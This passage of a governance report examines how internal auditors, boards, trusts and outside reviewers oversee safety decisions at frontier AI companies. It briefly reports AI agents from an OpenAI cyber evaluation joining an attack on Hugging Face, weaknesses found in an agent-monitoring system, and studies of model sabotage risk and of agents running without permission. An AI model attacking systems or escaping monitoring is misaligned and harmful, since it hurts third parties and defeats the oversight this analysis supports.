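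Giving auditors access to the most sensitive material, such as model weights (the files that contain a trained model), is itself a risk because a leak could be catastrophic. The paper recommends monitored sessions, time limits and secure rooms. As a precedent, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited access to the private reasoning of two of its models. If a company refuses access even on these terms, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

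Internal auditors could also make outside reviews more useful. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and didn't inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. An internal auditor could inspect that evidence and let the outside reviewer question the method. Schuett adds that the two should share information and use the same terms and thresholds so that the board can compare their reports.

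If the outside reviewer relies on the internal team's work and executives have captured that team, the board gets two reassuring reports based on the same bad evidence. Neither paper covers this risk of sharing work in depth.

### What the companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies score 0% on involving internal audit in AI governance: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Google DeepMind and xAI each score 10% for promising some kind of review without identifying an independent team to do it.

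Microsoft has the highest score, 50%, but its commitment is only part of one sentence: its framework is "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". This wording leaves open whether the auditors examine the safeguards themselves or only the paperwork.

SaferAI gives G42 25% for promising "independent internal audits to verify compliance with our policy". It also gives Anthropic 25%. In the older version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic expected audits of its security programme to include "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results", but didn't say that an internal audit function would carry them out. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, but this doesn't seem to have inflated G42's score here.

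G42 loses marks because SaferAI wants auditors who can review the risks and controls, not just check compliance. Suppose a policy requires a biology test before release, and staff run it on time. An auditor checking only compliance would be satisfied, but one checking whether the control works might notice that the test understated the danger, because the model does far better with a search tool, which the testers never gave it and any customer could.

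Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA very probably have teams that audit their accounts and IT systems. However, their frameworks give those teams no stated role in frontier AI safety. It is harder to guess whether younger companies such as Magic and Cohere have audit teams at all.

### An audit with numbers

An auditor could check whether staff complete the required tests before making routine safety decisions, such as giving another team access to an unreleased model or changing a filter. If the company made several hundred of these decisions over the past year, the auditor might pick 30 at random and compare the date of each decision with the dates of its tests.

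Suppose that 5% of all the decisions broke the rule. Each one that the auditor picks then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%.

This is a good result for a few days' work, because one breach proves that the rule can fail, and the auditor can then find out why. The auditor would need to check 59 decisions to raise the chance of finding a breach to 95%.

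Rarer breaches are much easier to miss. If 1% of decisions broke the rule, a sample of 30 would catch a breach only 26% of the time. A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since a company that broke the rule in 9% of decisions would still pass about one time in seventeen.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor has a complete list to choose from. When Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 without going to the safety board it shared with OpenAI, there was no board review to sample. An auditor who worked only from the board's records could have checked every one and found nothing wrong. It is safer to start from technical logs of who used which model, then look for the matching approval.

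Sampling makes little sense for major releases. A company might have four in a year, and if one broke the rule, an auditor who looked at two would miss it half the time. With so few, the auditor can examine them all.

Even then, the board would learn little from counting breaches. A process with a one-in-four chance of failing at each release would still get through four releases without a failure about 32% of the time. The auditor has to study each decision in depth, asking what evidence the decision-makers didn't see, whether anyone changed a pass mark and what happened to the people who disagreed. Major releases also deserve this attention because of the stakes, since a company may be able to tolerate a late test on one access request in twenty but can't tolerate even one dangerous release.

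### Evidence from other industries

Internal audit has long been used outside AI, and researchers have studied it extensively. Schuett cites research linking it to better financial performance, internal controls and fraud prevention. In a 2012 study, Steinbart and colleagues found that internal IT audits can improve information security, which may be the finding most relevant to an AI company's needs.

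Schuett's summary gives the direction of these results but not their size. As with the studies of bank risk officers, the link may only mean that well-run companies hire good auditors. Deterrence is also hard to measure, because good auditors may prevent some frauds while uncovering others that would have stayed hidden, so the number of known cases could rise even as misconduct fell.

Schuett also cites a 2020 study by Carcello and colleagues that links internal audit to a decline in perceived risk. That is encouraging if managers feel safer because the auditors got problems fixed, but worrying if they feel safer merely because an audit took place.

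Fraud is also easier for auditors to detect than a bad safety decision. A person who steals money usually knows it and leaves a trail in the accounts, while a team that misjudges the results of a biology test may have followed every rule and believed its own conclusion. The research gives some reason to expect that internal audit would help an AI company discover skipped tests, weak security and concealed incidents, but much less reason to expect that auditors would notice an honest mistake about what a model can do.

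### Skills and box-ticking

The shortage of people who know both auditing and frontier AI affects some audits far more than others. An auditor needs no machine learning expertise to establish that a test came after the decision it was meant to inform, or that an alarming result never reached the board. For harder questions, Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in audit. Gomez and colleagues would bring in outside specialists, who could fill some of the remaining gaps.

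Internal auditors at frontier AI companies lack an agreed standard, and hiring won't solve that. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established accounting rules. Schuett points out that no audit method for frontier AI exists yet, partly because the field hasn't settled on best practices to audit against, and that any method could soon be out of date. An auditor who thinks a biology test is too easy may therefore have no standard to cite when the head of research disagrees, even if the auditor is right.

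This makes box-ticking tempting for auditors, because checking whether a form is signed gives a definite answer and doesn't require arguing with a senior scientist. Companies also have a reason to accept box-ticking. Schuett expects the first frontier developer with an internal audit function to get most of the good publicity, and a superficial function might earn nearly as much praise as a thorough one.

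Directors can ask for audits of whether safeguards work, insist on seeing findings before management softens them, and keep a list of overdue fixes. They can also protect a chief audit executive who reports bad news. If directors do none of this, the auditors have nobody else inside the company to turn to.

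## Boards, trusts and controlling nonprofits

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can overrule them on any safety decision. A nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic choose most or all of their company's directors. These bodies have more formal power over a release than any risk officer or auditor, but they publish very little about how they use it.

### What a board can do about a release

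Suppose the directors of the company with the ambiguous biology results want it to handle the release well. Long before the launch, they can insist on approving the safety framework and every change to it, so that management can't raise the threshold when a model gets close to it. They can demand the full test results, call in the testers and ask the head of internal audit whether the tests are any good. They can order the chief executive to delay or reverse the release. As a last resort, they can dismiss the chief executive.

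Some of these powers are much easier to use than others. A board can ask for a report every month, but dismissing a chief executive may put the whole company at risk, and both sides know it. Delaying a single release is probably the most useful power, because the directors can disagree with the chief executive about one model and still work together on the next. Reversing a release is a weaker remedy. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but customers may already have misused it, and a model whose weights have been published can't be recalled.

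Directors also need to hear about a problem in time to act on it. They can commission a second opinion if they learn of the biology results three weeks before launch, but if they learn only the evening before, they must either trust management or cause an expensive public delay. Most will trust management. The board needs members who would not lose money or business by objecting, and at least a few who can tell a strong test from a weak one.

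Outside directors usually have other jobs, so they need a few technical staff who don't report to management, and a separate budget to hire their own lawyers and scientists. A board with neither has to rely on management to resolve any doubts about the evidence management provides.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, like many large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so their directors have duties under Delaware law. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law.

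The state's supreme court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and said directors can breach it by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, for instance by disregarding serious warnings. Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, which roughly means knowing they were neglecting their duty, so carelessness is not enough. William Allen, the judge in the Caremark case, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and for two decades courts dismissed most such claims early.

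*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made early dismissal less certain. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The directors argued that the company was subject to food regulation and that managers reported to them on operations. The court said this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself had to try to monitor it.

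A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't discuss it regularly, and directors heard about it mainly when management chose to tell them. The court let the main claim proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The Blue Bell case also settled, so neither case went to trial on whether the directors were liable.

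It is easy to argue that model safety is mission critical for a company whose main product is a frontier model. A board that never discussed dangerous capabilities would be in a position like Blue Bell's. But the duty reaches much less far than this comparison suggests:

- Courts apply it most readily to breaches of the law, and much more reluctantly to bad business risks. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company through which hackers had reached many customers, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law. California's Senate Bill 53 may make claims against AI companies easier, since it turns some broken safety promises into legal violations.
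- A poor system can be enough. If directors receive a safety report every quarter and discuss it honestly, they are probably protected even if the report misses the danger.
- The claim belongs to the company. Shareholders sue on its behalf for what it lost, so people harmed by a biological weapon couldn't use this duty to recover their own losses.

The duty is therefore likely to lead boards to create safety committees, put safety on their agendas and keep minutes, but it does much less to ensure that they make good decisions.

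### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had about as much legal power as a board can have when it dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the whole enterprise, and investors had no vote on its members. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

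The OpenAI board's legal power didn't protect it from a staff revolt. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with very few employees.

Participants have given different accounts of why Altman was dismissed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a law firm's review for the new board found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, prompted the dismissal. OpenAI's published summary of the review said that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also said the board had acted hastily, without giving him a chance to respond.

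Several of those involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which a federal jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, described a pattern of problems with honesty and candour rather than a single act (Lopatto, 2026). She learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

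Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Natasha McCauley, another former director, was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, Piedmont Exedra reported. She resigned after Altman's return.

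The accounts conflict less than they first seem to. The review may well be right that no dispute about a dangerous model caused the dismissal, but directors can't oversee safety decisions if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, whatever first made them suspicious. Because the former directors have a reason to defend what they did, the testimony of Murati, a senior executive who worked with Altman daily, is useful support for their account of his candour.

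The board weakened its position by explaining so little. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not tell them what he had done wrong. The board might have persuaded some of them with a documented record of information withheld from it, though many also had a financial interest in his return, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares at a high valuation. The directors had also used their most drastic power first. If they had refused to approve a release until they received certain documents, employees would have had much less reason to revolt.

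### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay releases.

The committee's current position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the corporation and holds special shares that let it appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the change because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the change, and Delaware News (2025) lists the primacy of OpenAI's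 safety mission among her main concerns.

Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counted 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the two states. Three bear most directly on safety decisions.

First, the committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can do more than check whether the company followed its procedures. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. In the biology example, the committee could block a release that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended and the chief executive had approved.

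Second, the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain notes that these issues include everything the committee decides. The rule is stricter than the ordinary duty in a public benefit corporation, where directors balance profit against other interests. It applies to the board, so it is less clear how far it restricts a chief executive who approves a release without a board vote.

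The third is continued supervision by the states. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the attorneys general can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and get 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken the arrangement. Few other companies must explain themselves to a state official who helped design their governance.

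Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits only on the foundation's board, but he attends the company's board meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The committee therefore has a chair who understands the evidence and a right to information that could have helped the 2023 board.

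The foundation's independence is less secure. In September 2026 every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly all of them were supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The agreements required the foundation to have, by late October, a second director who sits only on its own board. An AI safety researcher appointed in September seems to meet that requirement, and is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

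Staffing is a more practical problem. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), but they work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff, although the company must provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety", which is an odd way to describe a nonprofit with the power to halt the company's releases. If other directors share his view, the committee may not ask for the staff it needs.

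The committee's exact rights are also unclear. Under the restructuring terms, it was to have a contractual right to approve the company's safety actions, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or said what it counts as a safety action. As of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, didn't mention this right, so an employee who read it could think the chief executive's decision was nearly final.

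The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 showed why the scope of those rights matters, because OpenAI made several safety decisions that were not about releases. On June 27, its responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

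The committee is overseeing the investigation, but OpenAI has not said whether it told the committee about the earlier warnings. If it didn't, the committee had no chance to intervene. The directors would have more to explain if they had been told, because the evaluations continued even though they knew of the danger. Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI, but it relies largely on the company's own disclosures here, and its request for an account of what the committee knew seems reasonable.

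### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its public purpose from commercial pressure. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares (Class T) that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They can now elect four of the seven.

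Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for investors in October, kept the trust's board majority but changed who elects the remaining directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) shows who held each seat shortly before the listing.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
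|---|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Two | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| One | Voting preferred shareholders | Shareholders generally, as above | Yasmin Razavi |

The vacancy mattered because, with one of its four seats empty, the trust had elected only three of the six sitting directors, which is not a majority. The chief executive, loops notes, breaks ties. If the board had split evenly over whether to overrule Dario Amodei on a release, Amodei himself would have decided. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, but it was leaving that power unused.

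#### The trustees

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so shareholders have no say in the choice, although Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The risk is greater than usual because people who choose their own successors tend to choose people like themselves.

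Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Anthropic said at the time that trustees advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

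Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The objection is partly persuasive. Bernanke's experience of a financial crisis could help him recognise overconfident reassurance, but he would need technical help to judge a biology test.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Novartis has to show regulators that its products are safe, so Narasimhan is probably better prepared than most directors. Neither member has made a career in AI research, so the committee depends on good advisers.

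#### What the trust could do before a release

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the trustees learn about a release before the public does, but only after management has decided. Their newer right to request an outside review of the company's risk reports may not help much with a particular release, because the review could finish after the launch.

If the trustees thought the biology model too dangerous, they would first try to persuade management. If that failed, they could ask the four directors they elect to outvote the other three. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. These steps are formally possible, but they could take weeks, and replacing directors over one release would cause a crisis similar to OpenAI's in 2023. Frazier also saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to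 the board.

The trust may have more direct powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The article appeared four days before the S-1 became public. According to the S-1's cover pages, the trust's shares carry the power to elect and remove directors but otherwise have no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Any veto over a release would have to come from another source, such as the trust agreement, which loops noted was not public.

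#### How the trust could lose its powers

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It did not say how large the majority had to be. Anthropic saw this provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it also allowed investors, in principle, to remove the check on their own influence.

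The listing strengthened the founders' control. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and other employees have shares that vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker stresses that the structure is hard to change because several groups have to agree. Both can be right, since overruling the trust may be difficult for outside investors but fairly easy for founders and employees who already work together.

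If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected from investors but much less protected from management. The founders include the chief executive, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, and employees might side with him, as OpenAI's employees did with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board and sits on its nominating committee. Nasdaq allows this because the trust's control exempts Anthropic from the usual independence rules. It is strange that a structure meant to make the board more independent has let an executive join the committee that nominates its members.

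A reasonable case for giving the founders this much power is that investors who bought shares at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars will want fast growth, and founders who care about safety can resist them. The S-1 describes the founders as especially well suited to protect the mission. But this argument relies on the founders' judgement staying good, and their power offers little protection if they themselves want to release a model too early. The trust should matter more once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone.

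### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Outsiders know much less about how the boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which acquired xAI in February 2026) handle frontier AI safety. None of these companies has a trust or nonprofit that chooses its directors, and founders hold most of the votes at all three. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX are each both controlling shareholder and chief executive, so directors who blocked a release would be overruling someone who could replace them.

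Alphabet's chief executive doesn't control its shareholder votes, so its directors may be freer to disagree with him. In 2024 shareholders rejected a proposal, which the board opposed, to make the board's audit and compliance committee formally responsible for overseeing the company's AI work. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework named internal councils that would review the company's response when a model reached a warning level, but gave Alphabet's directors no comparable role. The directors may still discuss such models in private.

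Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee, but the company's safety framework leaves decisions about models to a leadership team. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so the Delaware cases on oversight do not govern its directors.

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The grades also cover whistleblower protections, so they are only a rough guide to the boards.

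### Who approved the end of Anthropic's pause commitment

A board that can change a company's safety rules can avoid enforcing them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

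Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". If Anthropic followed this procedure, the directors approved the removal and the trustees had a chance to comment. The trustees had no veto, and there appears to be no public record of what they advised.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop alone might have been good oversight or a failure of it. Directors may have examined the argument about competitors, heard the trustees' objections and decided that the promise would do more harm than good. They may equally have dropped it because keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. The company's ambiguous biology results had already made a sacrifice more likely than when it first made the promise.

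The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone, and some cited what competitors might do. Four companies with very different boards made similar changes, which suggests that competition had more influence than the structure of any one board. It also suggests that Anthropic's unusual structure didn't protect its pledge, although the trustees may not have wanted to protect it.

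Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust, where the trustees can state their views. An annual commentary comes too late to influence a particular change, but the trustees could at least use it to record whether they supported the change.

### Whether a board has ever stopped a release

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee does more than receive briefings is Kolter's sworn testimony in the Musk trial, since he is the person best placed to know. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

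But neither he nor OpenAI has said publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed before their release. His description could fit either a two-day delay to finish paperwork or a two-month delay to fix a serious flaw. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee only asked for delays that management could easily accept.

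No board or trust is publicly known to have permanently blocked a model that management wanted to release. Anthropic's board and trust, and the boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, are not publicly known to have even delayed one. The role of OpenAI's committee in the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is unclear.

Defenders of these bodies can fairly reply that good oversight often leaves no record. A chief executive who expects the committee to reject a model may never propose releasing it. A director's question in a private call can delay a launch by weeks without a vote. Kolter's account gives this some support, since he described many more informal delays than formal ones. Boards also have reasons to keep such disputes private. Managers may share bad news less freely if they expect it to become public, and attackers could learn from the details what a model can do.

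However, a board that never objected to anything would leave the same public record, so silence is weak evidence either way. Companies could provide better evidence without revealing secrets, for example by publishing each year how many releases the board reviewed, how many it delayed and by how long. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its committee used its powers. Outsiders have to ask because companies are "not required to make very much public", according to Aprill, quoted by Stokel-Walker.

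## External audit and outside review

Directors can demand a company's test records, but customers, investors and the public mostly see what the company chooses to publish. To learn more, they depend on outside reviewers to whom the company grants access. Frontier companies now grant this access fairly often, although they use "external review" to describe three quite different services.

### Testing a model, verifying a claim and auditing a company

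Outside testers try to find out what a model can do or whether its safeguards work. *Updates*, the nonprofit METR's list of its publications, includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Outsiders testing a biology model could measure how much it helps a novice, but they might never learn what the company did with their results.

Verification starts with a claim the company has made. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models carried a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. Reviewers can find gaps in such an argument, but the company decides what to claim. It might invite scrutiny of its sabotage tests and say nothing about its biology tests.

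An audit of the whole company is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to private information. An auditor would examine the biology test, the claim the company based on it, who saw the results, who objected and how staff were already using the model. Nobody appears to have completed an audit this broad at a frontier company.

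### From appointment to follow-up

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction.

The company and the auditor then agree on the audit's scope. If it covers only the last biology test, the auditor may never discover that staff dropped a harder one. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope when problems emerge and give them access to staff, records of decisions, training processes and the inner workings of models. They also want auditors to choose their own measures. For example, an auditor could grade a sample of the model's answers without seeing the company's grades.

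The auditor then writes a draft, and the company comments on it. Company staff may catch real mistakes, but they may also press for kinder wording. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while protecting the auditor's conclusions. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and obtained further evidence, and both organisations revised their documents before publication. The revisions probably improved both documents. A published list of the changes would let readers see how much the review had achieved.

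The company's board and executives should receive the full audit report, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review.

Follow-up on outside reviews is easy to neglect. In 2026 an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

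### Four levels of assurance

Audits can range from a two-week review based on the company's slides to a year-long one that relies very little on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access, and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
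| AAL-1 | Some private information; heavy reliance on what the company provides | Limited confidence, mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More private information; less reliance on the company's statements | More confidence, including about risks across the company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deep access across the company; few of its statements taken on trust | High confidence about systems and decision-making | Not yet feasible |
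| AAL-4 | Continuous access, enough to expose deliberate deception | No materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At level 1, an auditor of the biology model might test it for a few weeks and read the company's private analysis, but would largely have to trust that this was the version going on sale and that the company had handed over all its results. At level 2, the auditor could compare the company's account with committee records and interviews with the testers, though a company determined to hide a bad result might still succeed. At level 4, the company could not hide the result, but an auditor would probably need a reliable way to confirm which models the company had trained and which tests it had run, and the techniques for this don't exist yet.

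Brundage and colleagues suggest level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. Level 1 matches the best current practice, so companies could adopt it without waiting for new methods. They set level 2 as the near-term goal for companies closest to the state of the art. New dangers are likely to appear at those companies first, and many risks come from how a company behaves, which can't be seen by testing one system.

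Level 2 seems a sensible target even though it can't rule out fraud, because the known failures at AI companies mostly look like the result of optimism or confusion. OpenAI, for instance, left a model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. An auditor who could read the forecasts and question the people who made them would have a fair chance of noticing such a mistake.

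Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. However, the paper proposes checks on such organisations, such as accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it.

### What the companies promise

In its study of twelve safety frameworks, SaferAI gave G42 90% for external audit and Anthropic 75%. SaferAI had previously advised G42. Anthropic's score is based on an older version of its policy, in which the company promised an outside review about once a year. That review covered only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not the quality of the tests.

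All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Such a commitment might allow reviewers to publish criticism without the company's approval and limit the company to removing narrow categories of secrets. Without one, a reviewer's freedom to publish depends on a contract, which outsiders usually can't read. The scores don't show that any company has suppressed a finding.

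Anthropic's current policy goes further than the one SaferAI scored, because outside reviewers can now challenge the reasoning in the company's risk reports. In specified circumstances, reviewers must receive a report with few or no redactions, have no major conflicts of interest and publish their assessment. When Anthropic introduced this rule in February 2026, it said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already trying out the process. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

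The other leading companies keep more discretion in their frameworks, and their provisions for outside review do not commit them to an audit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind says it may use outside evaluators when it needs their expertise, and Meta also decides for itself when to consult outsiders. xAI says it may share fuller information with vetted testers and government agencies.

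Some companies have done more than their frameworks require. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. xAI did not take part. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed giving evaluators the same access as employees in September. All of these companies, or their parents, have since agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by December 31.

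### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outside reviewers the most thoroughly documented access so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In an updated review, METR added that it had not checked whether Anthropic was right to leave private evidence out of the report.

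METR saw far more from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also supplied workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

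METR's access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try unreleased models itself. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

#### The speed-up

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and, if so, how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

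Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main analysis found that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. So there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the figure of two is largely a judgement.

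METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR called its 80% guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Some pointed to other causes, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest.

#### The redactions

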